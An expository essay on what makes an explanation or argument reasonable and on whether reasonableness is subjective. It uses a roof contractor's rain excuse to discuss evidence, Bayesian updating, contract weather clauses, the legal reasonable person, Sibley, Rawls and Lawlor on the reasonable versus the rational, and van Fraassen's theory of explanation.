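# What Counts as a Reasonable Explanation: Subjectivity, Good Faith and the Limits of Relativism

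## Arguments, explanations and four ways a judgement can depend on someone

A reasonable explanation or argument meets some standard of good reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what that standard is and where it gets its authority. Some hold that it binds everyone, while others hold that it binds only the people or cultures that accept it. A popular version of the second view is that reasonableness is just a matter of opinion. The dispute belongs to epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and logic, and also arises in psychology, law and the theory of argumentation. Much of it arises because some words, especially "subjective", have several senses. One ordinary quarrel shows how most of those senses differ.

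A contractor agrees to repair a client's roof by the end of May and finishes twelve days late. The contractor says the repair was late because of rain. The client calls this explanation unreasonable.

The client may be objecting to a fact, a cause or an excuse. They may doubt that it rained. They may accept that it rained but think the crew could have worked under sheeting. Or they may accept that rain stopped the work but think a competent contractor allows for wet days in May. Answering one objection may not answer the others. A month of rain-gauge readings would settle whether it rained, but not whether the crew could have worked under sheeting.

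### Reasons to believe and reasons why

An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. An explanation is an account of why something is so, usually something people already accept as true. Both parties accept that the repair was late, so the contractor is explaining the lateness rather than trying to prove it. If the client doubts that it rained, the contractor needs an argument, with the gauge readings as its premises.

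Trudy Govier, in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, distinguishes the two by what the speaker and audience already believe. An arguer typically starts from premises the audience accepts and tries to persuade them of a conclusion that is in doubt. An explainer starts from a fact already accepted and may offer a cause that nobody has heard of before. The difference is hard to see in English, where "because", "since" and "thus" are used for both and "why?" can be a request for either. Govier's example is the question of why Jesse Jackson's 1984 trip to Cuba received so little media attention. Someone asking it might want the causes of the thin coverage, evidence that it was thin, or a moral or political defence of it.

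The logician S. N. Thomas wanted to drop the distinction between arguments and explanations because one passage can be both. Govier concedes the overlap. "It rained all week and nobody can lay felt on a wet roof, so the crew did nothing" is an argument to a client who was abroad that week, and an explanation to one who saw that the crew wasn't working. Thomas's further claim, that the same criteria serve for judging both, is much harder to defend. Govier answers it with two examples from the philosophers of science Wesley Salmon and Michael Scriven. If doctors are nearly always right about which children will catch measles, a doctor's prediction is good evidence that Susan will catch it, but it doesn't explain why she does. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, so syphilis is poor evidence that a patient will develop it, yet when a patient does have paresis, syphilis explains it. Similarly,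 in the contractor's case, a neighbour's diary entry reading "wet again" is evidence of rain but doesn't explain the crew's delay.

*Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning* (Mayes, 2010) treats argument and explanation as distinct forms of reasoning that are easy to conflate. On Govier's account of the article, the distinction depends on whether the speaker takes the claim as accepted or disputed. Speakers can misjudge whether a claim is accepted, and so explain something that still needs an argument. A client who hears a fluent account of how the rain stopped the work may then believe that it did, though nobody has given any evidence of it.

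An explanation can also become part of an argument. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Inductive Logic*, a camper explains that the water boiled quickly because the campsite is at a high altitude. A friend who slept through the drive up instead infers from the quick boiling that the campsite must be well above sea level. Philosophers call the friend's reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The client reasons the same way in concluding that rain made the repair late, since rain would explain the delay and nothing else seems to.

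### How premises support a conclusion

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose the contractor argues that nobody works on this roof on wet days and that the first ten working days of May were wet, so nobody worked on it on those days. If the crew put up a tent and worked on two of the wet days, the argument is still valid but not sound, so a client can accept that it is valid and still reject its conclusion.

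Most everyday arguments offer only inductive support, meaning that the premises make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. For example, if wet days have stopped the crew in the past, that is a reason to expect that the next one will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) points to a useful test for telling inductive support from deductive validity. In standard logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, but it can weaken inductive support. If the client learns that the crew has just bought a tent, the old record of stoppages becomes a much weaker reason to expect another.

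Unlike validity and soundness, which are properties of arguments, justification in the sense needed here is a property of beliefs. A belief is justified when the believer's evidence or reasons adequately support it. In the best-known strict version, from Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985), an attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, nobody has evidence that the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgement. A justified belief can be false, as the client's would be if the weather office had printed the wrong month's figures.

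"Adequately support" sounds vague, and for a single piece of evidence probability theory offers something more exact. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Writing H for the claim and E for the evidence:

LR = P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using this number. The new odds of a claim equal its old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, where the odds are the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its denial.

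Suppose a weather-station record showing rain on most working days in May has a probability of 0.8 if rain caused the delay and 0.2 if something else did. The likelihood ratio is then 4. A client who starts with a probability of 0.5 that rain was the cause, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. The contractor's word alone is weaker evidence. If contractors in this position blame rain nine times in ten when rain is the cause, and six times in ten when it is not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the same client moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The client therefore has a fair reason to ask for records.

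A more suspicious client might start with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The same weather record would raise this client's odds to even, a probability of 0.5. The two clients reach different probabilities even though they agree on how strongly the record supports the contractor.

### Four things "subjective" can mean

"That's subjective" usually means a judgement depends on someone. But a judgement can depend on a person's attitudes, the rules of a group or system, the evidence a person has, or the question somebody is asking.

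Dependence on attitudes is the most radical of these. From here on, "subjectivism" means the view that a piece of reasoning is good for a person just when that person accepts it as good. In the roof example, this makes the contractor's explanation good for the contractor, who finds it convincing, and bad for the client, who does not, and there is nothing more to find out about whether it is good. This view has odd results. If the client's mood improves and the client then accepts the explanation, it becomes a good one for the client, although nothing about the rain, the roof or the records has changed. The contractor could also never discover that an explanation they still accept had been bad all along.

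Dependence on rules is easier to accept, and it is common in construction contracts. *’Tis the Season for Exceptionally Adverse Weather*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick Elliott, compares two standard forms used in Britain. The JCT form allows extra time for "exceptionally adverse weather conditions" without defining them, and leaves the decision to a contract administrator who must act impartially. Under the NEC form, weather qualifies if past records show that the month's measurements would occur, on average, less than once in ten years. The NEC form may also allow the contractor extra money for weather, which the JCT form does not. The same wet month can therefore excuse a contractor under one form but not the other.

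Sometimes the parties have agreed to a contract but disagree about what a rule in it means. The standard clause for US federal building work, FAR's *Default (Fixed-Price Construction)* (1984), excuses delay from "unusually severe weather" if the cause was unforeseeable and the contractor was not at fault. In a case before the ASBCA, the US appeals board for military contracts, the government complained that the board had apparently excused every day colder than the historical average. The government wanted to excuse only the days beyond the usual number for that month. If a month has twelve such days instead of the usual eight, the first method excuses all twelve and the second excuses four.

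None of this makes the verdict a matter of taste. Once the rule is fixed, a party can still apply it wrongly, just as a temperature reading can be wrong on the scale it uses. Epistemic relativism claims that the rules for what evidence justifies what belief are also local arrangements, and that no set of them is correct. Differences between building contracts are no evidence for this claim, because contract rules divide a risk, and the parties are free to divide it as they like.

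Dependence on evidence is the kind people most often mistake for subjectivism. Suppose the client has an airport weather station's record showing three wet days in May, and the contractor has readings from a gauge on the site showing ten. NEC's *Weather risk under NEC4 contracts* warns that the agreed station may stand many kilometres from the work and record conditions the site never had. Both parties may follow the same rule, to believe what their total evidence supports, and therefore reach different conclusions about whether May was wet.

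A client put a real dispute to NEC after a river flooded a site under a contract that used the once-in-ten-years test. The client had 57 years of river levels, in which the river had passed the level on the day of the flood 17 times, or about once every 3.4 years. The contractor wanted to count only the last ten years, in which that day's level was probably among the highest. NEC sided with the client because the contract called for all the data, and the contractor had confused a once-in-ten-years average with an average of the last ten years. Since the longer record was available, the contractor was simply applying the rule badly.

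The contractor might instead have only the ten-year record, with no higher level in it. Compared here are two possibilities, that the river passes this level once every 3.4 years on average or once every twenty. If floods arrive independently, the probability of ten years without one is about 0.05 on the first possibility and about 0.61 on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of the rarer rate. Starting from 0.5 on each, the contractor should be about 92 per cent confident that the flood was exceptional. The client, with 57 years of levels, should be confident that it was not. One of them is wrong about the river, but both are reasonable, because "being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evidence*, 2006).

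This tolerance ends once the client hands over the other 47 years of records. The contractor then has to take them into account, and cannot keep citing the convenient decade without some reason to think that the river has changed. Philosophers disagree about a contractor who could have looked up the older records but never bothered. Hilary Kornblith ties justification to responsible inquiry and would fault the contractor for holding the belief. Feldman and Conee assess the belief separately from the inquiry, so the belief may be justified because it fits the evidence the contractor has, even though the contractor investigated poorly.

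Starting probabilities make it harder to separate evidence from attitude. Evidentialists say that two people with the same evidence are justified in exactly the same beliefs, while many Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, say that justification also depends on the probabilities each person started with. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, argues that such a view amounts to a kind of relativism about justification, since a person who starts out nearly certain of a belief needs stronger evidence before having to give it up. This view is still far from subjectivism, because the suspicious client may start at 0.2 but does not get to decide how strong the weather record is as evidence or how to update on it.

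The last way a judgement can depend on someone is through the question they are asking. "Why was the repair late?" may mean why it was late rather than on time, or why it was late when the roof next door, in the same weather, was finished by May. Rain may explain the first but cannot by itself explain the second. The answer also depends on why someone is asking. Fenwick Elliott quote a judge in *Cardy v Taylor* who traced a delay from bad weather back to a bad design, because with a proper design the work would never have run into that weather. The weather is the relevant explanation for someone asking what stopped the crew that week, but someone asking who ought to pay should hear about the design. Both explanations can be true. A judgement that varies in this way is interest-relative, and specifying the question removes the variation.

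So "it depends on the person" does not by itself mean "anything goes". Kusch's *A Primer on Relativism* describes a version of "anything goes" in which people may choose whatever rules of evidence make their favourite beliefs count as rational. It lists this idea among the theses associated with relativism, but adds that few relativists endorse it.

From here on, an objective standard is one whose verdicts do not depend on whether a person or group accepts it. "Believe what your total evidence supports" could be objective in this sense even though its verdicts differ between the contractor and the client. Littlejohn, in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, defends a more demanding view, on which a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge, and therefore only if it is true. On this view, the contractor with ten years of river levels was never justified, however careful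 the reasoning. Littlejohn admits that most philosophers regard such a view as hopeless, and an objective account of reasonableness does not need it.

Such an account does need a standard that holds for the contractor and the client whether or not they accept it. The first question is whether there is one. The second is about good faith. If the contractor does not believe the story about the rain, is the explanation at fault, or only the contractor? The third is about fallacies, which are roughly arguments that seem better than they are. If some arguments are bad even when everyone in the room finds them convincing, that looks like proof that not all standards of reasoning are matters of opinion, but it is not yet clear how much it proves.

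## The reasonable and the rational

Suppose it did rain for most of May, but the contractor spent the few dry days on a better-paid job. If the contract sets no penalty for lateness and the client is unlikely to hire them again, this may have been a clever business decision. The client can still call it unreasonable without meaning that the contractor was stupid.

"Rational" and "reasonable" come from the same Latin root, and people often use them interchangeably. Where they differ, "reasonable" seems to involve other people's interests, and therefore values, so many people conclude that reasonableness must be subjective.

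### From Sibley to Lawlor

W. M. Sibley distinguished the reasonable from the rational in a 1953 article that Xavier (2025) translated into Portuguese as *O racional versus o razoável*. In Sibley's example, A and B have equally strong claims to a sum of money, perhaps the commission on a sale they both worked on. A can keep all of it and does, ignoring B's claim. Sibley calls A unreasonable but not necessarily irrational. On his account, rational people understand their own ends, choose the ones they truly prefer, take the means best supported by the evidence, and act on their decisions. A selfish person can do all of this. A would be irrational only if keeping the money damaged A's own interests, for example because B was about to offer A a better deal.

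A is unwilling to give B's loss any weight for its own sake. A prudent egoist pays attention to other people's interests, but only because other people can help or get in the way. Reasonable people let those interests influence the decision directly, and defend it by a principle that the other side can also appeal to. Sibley doubts that intelligence alone can bring an egoist to do this. It gives an egoist a reason to be fair only when unfairness would harm the egoist's own interests.

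Sibley applies the distinction only where moral judgements are involved. When an investment fails and someone says the risk was reasonable, they mean only that an intelligent person would have taken it on the evidence. People often call explanations reasonable in the same sense. "Rain stopped the crew" is reasonable if the evidence supports it. Fairness becomes relevant when the contractor offers the rain as an excuse, because the contractor is then asking the client to bear a cost.

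John Rawls took up Sibley's distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993), a theory of how citizens with different religions and moral outlooks can share political institutions. For Rawls, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation that others can accept, and keep to them as long as others do. A contractor may be rational, but isn't reasonable, in proposing that the client pay for every wet day while the contractor keeps the savings from every dry one. Reasonable people also accept that conscientious people will disagree, for reasons Rawls calls the burdens of judgement.

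Rawls calls the reasonable and the rational "two distinct and independent" ideas. Young (2005) explains in *The (Un)Reasonableness of Rawlsian Rationality* that Rawls needs them to be separate because his theory asks citizens to give up the unlimited pursuit of their own ambitions. *Finding Reasons for being Reasonable* (2015) objects that in Rawls's own arguments the reasonable seems to derive from the rational. If so, people have reason to keep to fair terms only when doing so serves their ends, and Rawls has little to say to someone whose ends it does not serve.

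T. M. Scanlon made reasonableness the test of right and wrong in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong, on this view, if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. For example, a client could reasonably reject a principle that let contractors leave a roof open whenever a better job turned up, because the client could lose the contents of a house under it, while the contractor would lose only some profit without it. To reject a principle reasonably, a person needs an objection that is strong compared with the objections other people would have to the alternatives, so the test relies on judgements about how strong each objection is.

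Krista Lawlor's *Being Reasonable* (2026) extends the idea from fairness to value of every kind. Lawlor thinks that reasonable people register everything good and bad in a situation, including what other people see. In one of her cases, the owner of a roofing business tells a young employee that if he falls off a roof, the owner will take him to hospital, where he must say that a car hit him. Lawlor grants that this might be a rational way to save on insurance, but she thinks it is unreasonable because the owner ignores what would happen to the employee, who would have no guarantee of money for his hospital stay or recovery.

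Seeing what matters most is not enough either, because a person may still not act on it. In *What a Traffic Jam Can Teach You About Morality*, Lawlor imagines a driver who has got into a left-turn lane by mistake and is waiting to merge back, with an ambulance stuck behind. The driver sees the ambulance and hears the siren, but keeps waiting to avoid losing a few minutes.

How much "reasonable" and "rational" differ depends partly on how one defines "rational". In Philosophy Talk's radio discussion *Why Be Reasonable?* (2026), Lawlor concedes that the difference disappears on a broad enough definition. If rational people must also choose good ends, the roofing owner is irrational as well as unreasonable. Theorists of argument use "reasonable" in other ways. *Delineating The Reasonable And Rational For Humans* (2014) contrasts Chaim Perelman's sense, which depends on an audience, with the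 pragma-dialectical sense, which depends on rules for critical discussion.

### What can be reasonable at all

In *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, Forcehimes (2025) argues that something can be reasonable or unreasonable only if reasoning caused it in the right way. He calls everything else, such as rain, "areasonable". A friend's hand-washing is areasonable if a brain tumour causes it, but your belief that hand-washing helps prevent disease is open to assessment if you reached it through careful thought.

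According to a rival theory, a belief is open to assessment only if the believer would have dropped it on judging that there was good reason to. Forcehimes tests this by imagining a car that secretly scans your brain, ready to make you believe that a seat belt would help and put yours on if you don't do so yourself. You think about crashes, reach that belief on your own, and put on your seat belt, so the car never intervenes. You would have ended up with the belief whatever you had judged, so it is areasonable on the rival theory. Forcehimes thinks this is plainly wrong, because the device played no part in your reasoning.

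Forcehimes also claims that being open to assessment is all or nothing, which is harder to accept in the case of a small child who is only starting to reason. His theory may conflict with Lawlor's view of emotions. Lawlor says that anger at a theft can be reasonable if it is proportionate to the wrong, even if the angry person did no reasoning. Forcehimes leaves open whether feelings are assessable, but on his theory anger that owed nothing to reasoning would be areasonable. He and Lawlor do agree that people cannot put a belief beyond criticism just by calling it a matter of taste. For Forcehimes, whether a belief is open to criticism depends on how it came about.

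### The reasonable person in law

Courts usually decide whether someone was reasonable by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Lawlor's *Knowledge and Reasonableness* uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's explanation of why the law has such standards. A rule that drivers must always stop, look and listen would delay someone rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, so the law requires reasonable care and leaves the details to judgement.

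Lawyers commonly trace the test to *Vaughan v Menlove*, an 1837 English case. A farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. The court answered that a standard based on each person's judgement would be as variable as the length of each person's foot, and held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

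Lawyers therefore call the test objective, meaning that defendants cannot pass it just by sincerely believing they were careful. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Nature of Reasonableness* that many American courts would still consider a defendant's age and physical disability, but generally not race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Lawlor adds that what is reasonable depends on what a person should already know. In a probability exam, it may be reasonable to assume that a dropped thumbtack is equally likely to land point up or point down, but the same assumption is unreasonable for a cyclist behind a truck that is shedding tacks.

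The reasonable person is not simply the average person. In *The T. J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court found the owners at fault because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The UK Supreme Court made a similar point in 2014 about "the man on the Clapham omnibus", the traditional English image of the reasonable person. It held that evidence of what real bus passengers would have done is irrelevant.

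Some legal theorists offer a formula instead. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that sheeting an open roof costs £300 and would prevent a one-in-ten chance of £5,000 of rain damage. Then B is £300 and P × L is £500, so leaving the roof open is negligent. The arithmetic is not a matter of opinion, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a loss and how large it is.

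Critics charge that the reasonable person has the habits of whichever group dominates the courts. In 2014, France replaced the legal phrase *bon père de famille* (good father of a family) with "reasonable", but the amendment's sponsors said that the two notions were identical. If judges had been reading one group's habits into the old phrase, they could keep doing so with a new phrase that means the same thing. Spruill and Lewis (2023) explain in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* that people's social circumstances shape what they judge to be reasonable, which gives the worry a psychological basis.

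Lawlor discusses a case where this matters a great deal. In 1992, Yoshihiro Hattori, a Japanese exchange student in Louisiana, went to the wrong house while looking for a Halloween party, and the frightened homeowner shot him dead. A jury acquitted the homeowner, but a judge in a later civil case found the shooting unjustified. Jurors who would have been just as frightened may find such fear reasonable simply because it is familiar.

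The charge that a jury mistook its own habits for reasonableness is a serious criticism of how courts apply the test, but it does not support subjectivism, because it implies that the jury got something wrong. It does show that lawyers use "objective" in a weaker sense than this inquiry needs. *Vaughan v Menlove* rules out a standard that depends on what the defendant accepts, but leaves open whether the standard depends on what the community accepts.

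### How people use the two words

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary speakers distinguish "rational" from "reasonable" as philosophers do. They asked 239 online workers for three words describing people who behave rationally and three describing people who behave reasonably. Participants tended to describe rational people as logical and analytical, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair.

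The researchers then listed the 100 nouns that most often followed each adjective in more than five billion words of online news. Coders who did not know the hypothesis judged that 40 per cent of the nouns after "reasonable" concerned circumstances or other people, as "precaution" does, compared with 4 per cent of the nouns after "rational". In Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts, the figures were 43 to 56 per cent for the equivalents of "reasonable" and 5 to 14 per cent for those of "rational". News writers were also more likely to put "the" before phrases like "rational decision" and "a" before phrases like "reasonable decision", which suggests they think a situation can allow several reasonable choices.

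Economic games gave similar results. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and participants expected a reasonable person to give 7 to 20 per cent more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants split almost evenly over whether a rational person would betray or cooperate (197 to 190), while 303 out of 387 expected a reasonable person to cooperate. But they also rated punishing a player who had not cooperated as reasonable, though not kind.

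Most of these participants were North American, so the team repeated two of the studies in Pakistan with about 610 bank managers, street merchants, and rural people who lived mostly by barter. Overall, they too expected reasonable people to give more. The difference was clear among the merchants and barterers, but weaker and not statistically significant among the bank managers (P = 0.075). Because the distinction was weakest in the most educated group, it is unlikely to be a product of Western-style education. *Metajudgment*, a later review of research in several societies, finds that beliefs about good judgement are largely consistent across cultures, while individuals vary their standards with the situation.

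In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) compared what people consider reasonable with what they consider average and ideal. Participants estimated that the average delay before a criminal trial was seventeen weeks, the ideal delay seven, and the reasonable delay ten. Their reasonable figure for delays in construction work also fell between the average and the ideal.

Tobia and colleagues repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries. They randomly assigned each person to estimate the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount of 33 things. In nine countries, the median reasonable answer fell between the other two medians, or equalled one of them, on at least 85 per cent of the questions. In India it did so on only 30 per cent, no better than chance. Some of the Indian answers were odd in other ways (the ideal percentage of bullied pupils was higher than the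 average), so participants may have misunderstood some questions.

Italian participants thought that a football field near houses could reasonably hold twenty loud events a year, while American participants said ten. Each figure lay between that group's average and ideal. The researchers recruited people differently in each country, so these numbers are weak evidence of national differences. The shared pattern is better supported, and it gives some support to the worry about habits. If people base their idea of the reasonable partly on what they think is common, a bad habit will seem more reasonable as it spreads.

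An experiment by Christopher Jaeger, described by Tobia and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Jaeger gave 99 Americans descriptions of accidents and told them that either 10 per cent or 90 per cent of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution. The percentage affected whether they found the defendant negligent, but telling them whether the precaution was worth its cost had no effect. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the ordinary idea of reasonableness is neither a cost-benefit calculation nor a demanding moral standard. But evidence about what people call reasonable cannot show that they are right, and the court in *The T. J. Hooper* did not accept that a practice was reasonable just because it was common.

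### Do values make reasonableness subjective?

Most of this evidence suggests that values have some part in judgements of reasonableness. The popular argument from there to subjectivism is short:

1. Whether something is reasonable depends partly on what is valuable.
2. Therefore, whether it is reasonable is subjective.

The argument is invalid as it stands. If people can be right or wrong about what is valuable, its premise could be true and its conclusion false. It needs the further premise that what is valuable for a person depends only on what that person accepts as valuable. Even then, it shows only that reasonableness depends partly on attitudes, because a contractor who cares only about money can still be wrong about whether sheeting the roof would save money.

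Someone might defend the missing premise by saying that values always depend on a point of view, and Sibley agrees that they do. Suppose that A is rich and B is desperate. The claim that it would be better for B to have the money is made from some point of view other than A's. For moral judgements, Sibley chooses the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. A can be mistaken about what this spectator would prefer, and remains unreasonable by that standard even while rejecting it. So a judgement can depend on a point of view without depending on each person's acceptance. A relativist could still reply that impartiality is just our own group's convention, like the rules of spelling, which people can get wrong whether or not they care about them.

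Lawlor says that "Being reasonable is not subjective". She contrasts it with whether liquorice tastes good, a question that seems to have no right answer. Someone who keeps phoning a sleeping friend at 3 a.m. just to chat is unreasonable, whatever they say in their own defence. Lawlor thinks people disagree about harder questions, such as assisted dying, because the values involved are complex and compete.

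The 3 a.m. case is good evidence against the view that what is reasonable depends only on what each person accepts. It is weaker evidence against the view that it depends only on what a group accepts, since most groups dislike being woken up. To answer the group view, Lawlor also needs the premise that there are facts about what matters and that people can get them wrong. She appears to accept this premise. In a passage quoted in The Spectator's *Is it better to be reasonable or rational?* (2026), she says that we want the people we work with to "accurately track value", which is possible only if there are facts about value.

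This dispute matters less when the question is whether an explanation is true. Lawlor's example is Justin, who is helping with a yearly bird count. He could catch each bird to make sure that it isn't a rare lookalike, but the count has to cover many birds and can tolerate a few mistakes. If mistakes mattered more, he would need to check more carefully. Justin's aims affect how much evidence he needs before he can stop checking, but not how strongly a glimpse of a bird supports one species over another. Similarly, a client with a lot of money at stake may reasonably ask the contractor for more records, but the cost of the repair doesn't change a weather record's likelihood ratio of 4.

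## What makes an explanation reasonable

"Rain made the repair late" is a correct explanation if rain did hold up the work. It is reasonable for the client to accept if the client's evidence adequately supports it. It is satisfying if it makes the client feel that they understand the delay. People use "reasonable" for all three qualities, which often occur together, but none guarantees another.

Suppose the weather records are genuine, but the crew spent the wet days on an indoor job they would have taken in any weather. A client who has seen the records and doesn't know about the other job may reasonably accept the weather as the explanation, even though it is incorrect. A charming contractor may satisfy the client without any records. A correct explanation that dwells on the chemistry of roofing adhesive may baffle the client. Peter Achinstein, whose theory Salmon discusses in *Four Decades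 of Scientific Explanation* (1989), would call that last explanation correct but not good, because a good explanation must also suit what its audience knows and wants to know.

### The question and its contrast

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known theory of how explanations depend on context in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact that the asker wants explained. The contrast class is the topic together with the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation is the kind of connection the asker wants between the answer and the topic, such as cause to effect. Speakers usually state only the topic, and the context determines the rest.

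The right answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which alternatives the asker has in mind, even if nothing about Adam changes. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the question is why he didn't throw the apple away or hand it back to Eve, but a bad one if the question is why he didn't eat a pear or a pomegranate, since a pear would have satisfied his hunger just as well. A better answer to the second question is that the apple was the fruit Eve gave him. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes an explanation as showing, very roughly, what selected the actual fact from the possibilities in its contrast class.

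Sometimes changing the contrast leaves no answer. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers do not. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose someone asks why the mayor has paresis when the other members of his country club do not, and they have all had untreated syphilis too. Syphilis no longer sets him apart, and doctors may know of nothing else that does.

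The relevance relation can vary too. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks why the porch light is on, and his teenage son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The son is being cheeky if his father wants to know whether they are expecting guests, but he has told him what he needs to know if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit.

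Askers can also get the question wrong. On van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises only if the topic is true, all its alternatives are false, and nothing already known rules out an answer. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" Salmon knew of no proof that anyone had killed Hoffa, an American union leader who disappeared in 1975, so the proper response was to correct the question. When a question does arise, van Fraassen grades its answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and how they compare with other available answers.

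### Can any truth explain any other?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that the formal theory puts no limit on the relevance relation. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Let P be the topic, X the contrast class and A any true statement whatever. Someone can then define a relation with a single pair in it:

R = {⟨A, ⟨P, X⟩⟩}

If P is the claim that the repair was late and A is the claim that Brutus stabbed Caesar, then A bears R to the topic and its contrast class simply because R contains that pair. "Because Brutus stabbed Caesar" therefore meets every formal condition for answering the client's question. The same construction works for any two truths, so any truth can explain any other.

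Their other example is less artificial. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. An astrologer answers by describing the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth. This answer gets full marks on all three of van Fraassen's tests. The description is true, as astronomical records confirm. It strongly favours the topic, because an ingenious astrologer can derive the date of death from it. And according to astrology, no rival answer does better.

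Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory. Van Fraassen says that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context only selects among these factors. Since astral influence is not part of accepted science, he too would reject the question about Kennedy. This is a fair defence, but it means the theory relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from non-explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that the theory then gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

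It also raises the question of what to say about people who accept astrology. Lloyd and Anderson grant that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. They add that our theories are our only means of telling which relations are objective. Both points are plausible as claims about when it is reasonable to accept an explanation, but neither shows that accepting a theory makes its explanations correct. Similarly, a thermometer may be a nurse's only means of telling a patient's temperature, but the temperature does not depend on the reading.

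According to Kitcher and Salmon, van Fraassen must choose between two positions he dislikes. If relevance has no objective limit, anything can count as an explanation. If it has one, then theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies. Only the first position would help a subjectivist, and Salmon acknowledges that van Fraassen never meant to defend it.

Van Fraassen's best case for a deeper dependence on context is a short story about a tower. A French nobleman tells a guest that the shadow on his terrace is long because the tower is tall. A maid later tells the guest that the nobleman killed a woman he loved, and built the tower that tall so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In the maid's context, it seems, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Kitcher and Salmon answer that the nobleman's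 wish for such a shadow explains the height. This seems right, because the tower would have been just as tall even if constant cloud had kept it from ever casting a shadow.

People's interests would threaten the objectivity of an explanation if they made the same answer correct for one person and incorrect for another, even though both had asked exactly the same question, with the same contrast and the same relevance relation. It is harmless if their interests only lead them to ask different questions.

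Van Fraassen borrows an example from N. R. Hanson in which a doctor attributes a death in a road accident to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to defective brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what else could have prevented the accident, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given. Both may be correct, because they are answering different questions. But choosing the question does not let them choose which answers to it are correct. If the driver would have seen nothing in time even with the shrubbery gone, the planner's explanation is incorrect.

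### Inference to the best explanation

A client who blames the rain because it would explain the delay is using inference to the best explanation. In its simplest form, the rule is to list the candidate explanations and believe the best one. "Best" usually refers to virtues such as scope (how much the explanation covers), simplicity, and fit with what is already well established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the discovery of Neptune as an example. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier thought an undiscovered planet was a better explanation than an error in a theory that had succeeded for so long. Observers soon found the planet.

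Van Fraassen thinks such virtues give people reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. A simple theory is easier to work with, but he finds it "surely absurd to think that the world is more likely to be simple". He also argues that better explanations are more informative, and that a more informative theory has more ways of being false. "Rain stopped the crew on ten days in May" gives the client more information than "rain stopped the crew", and cannot be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this point is obvious only when one theory adds something to the other. The point does not help the client decide whether to blame the rain or a shortage of tiles.

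Van Fraassen's most influential objection is that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen himself, argue that even if the best explanation of the evidence is generally true, inference to the best explanation needs an extra premise. People can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so they need a reason to think that the best one is among them. For example, Leverrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which nobody ever found. The correct explanation needed Einstein's theory of gravity, which did not yet exist.

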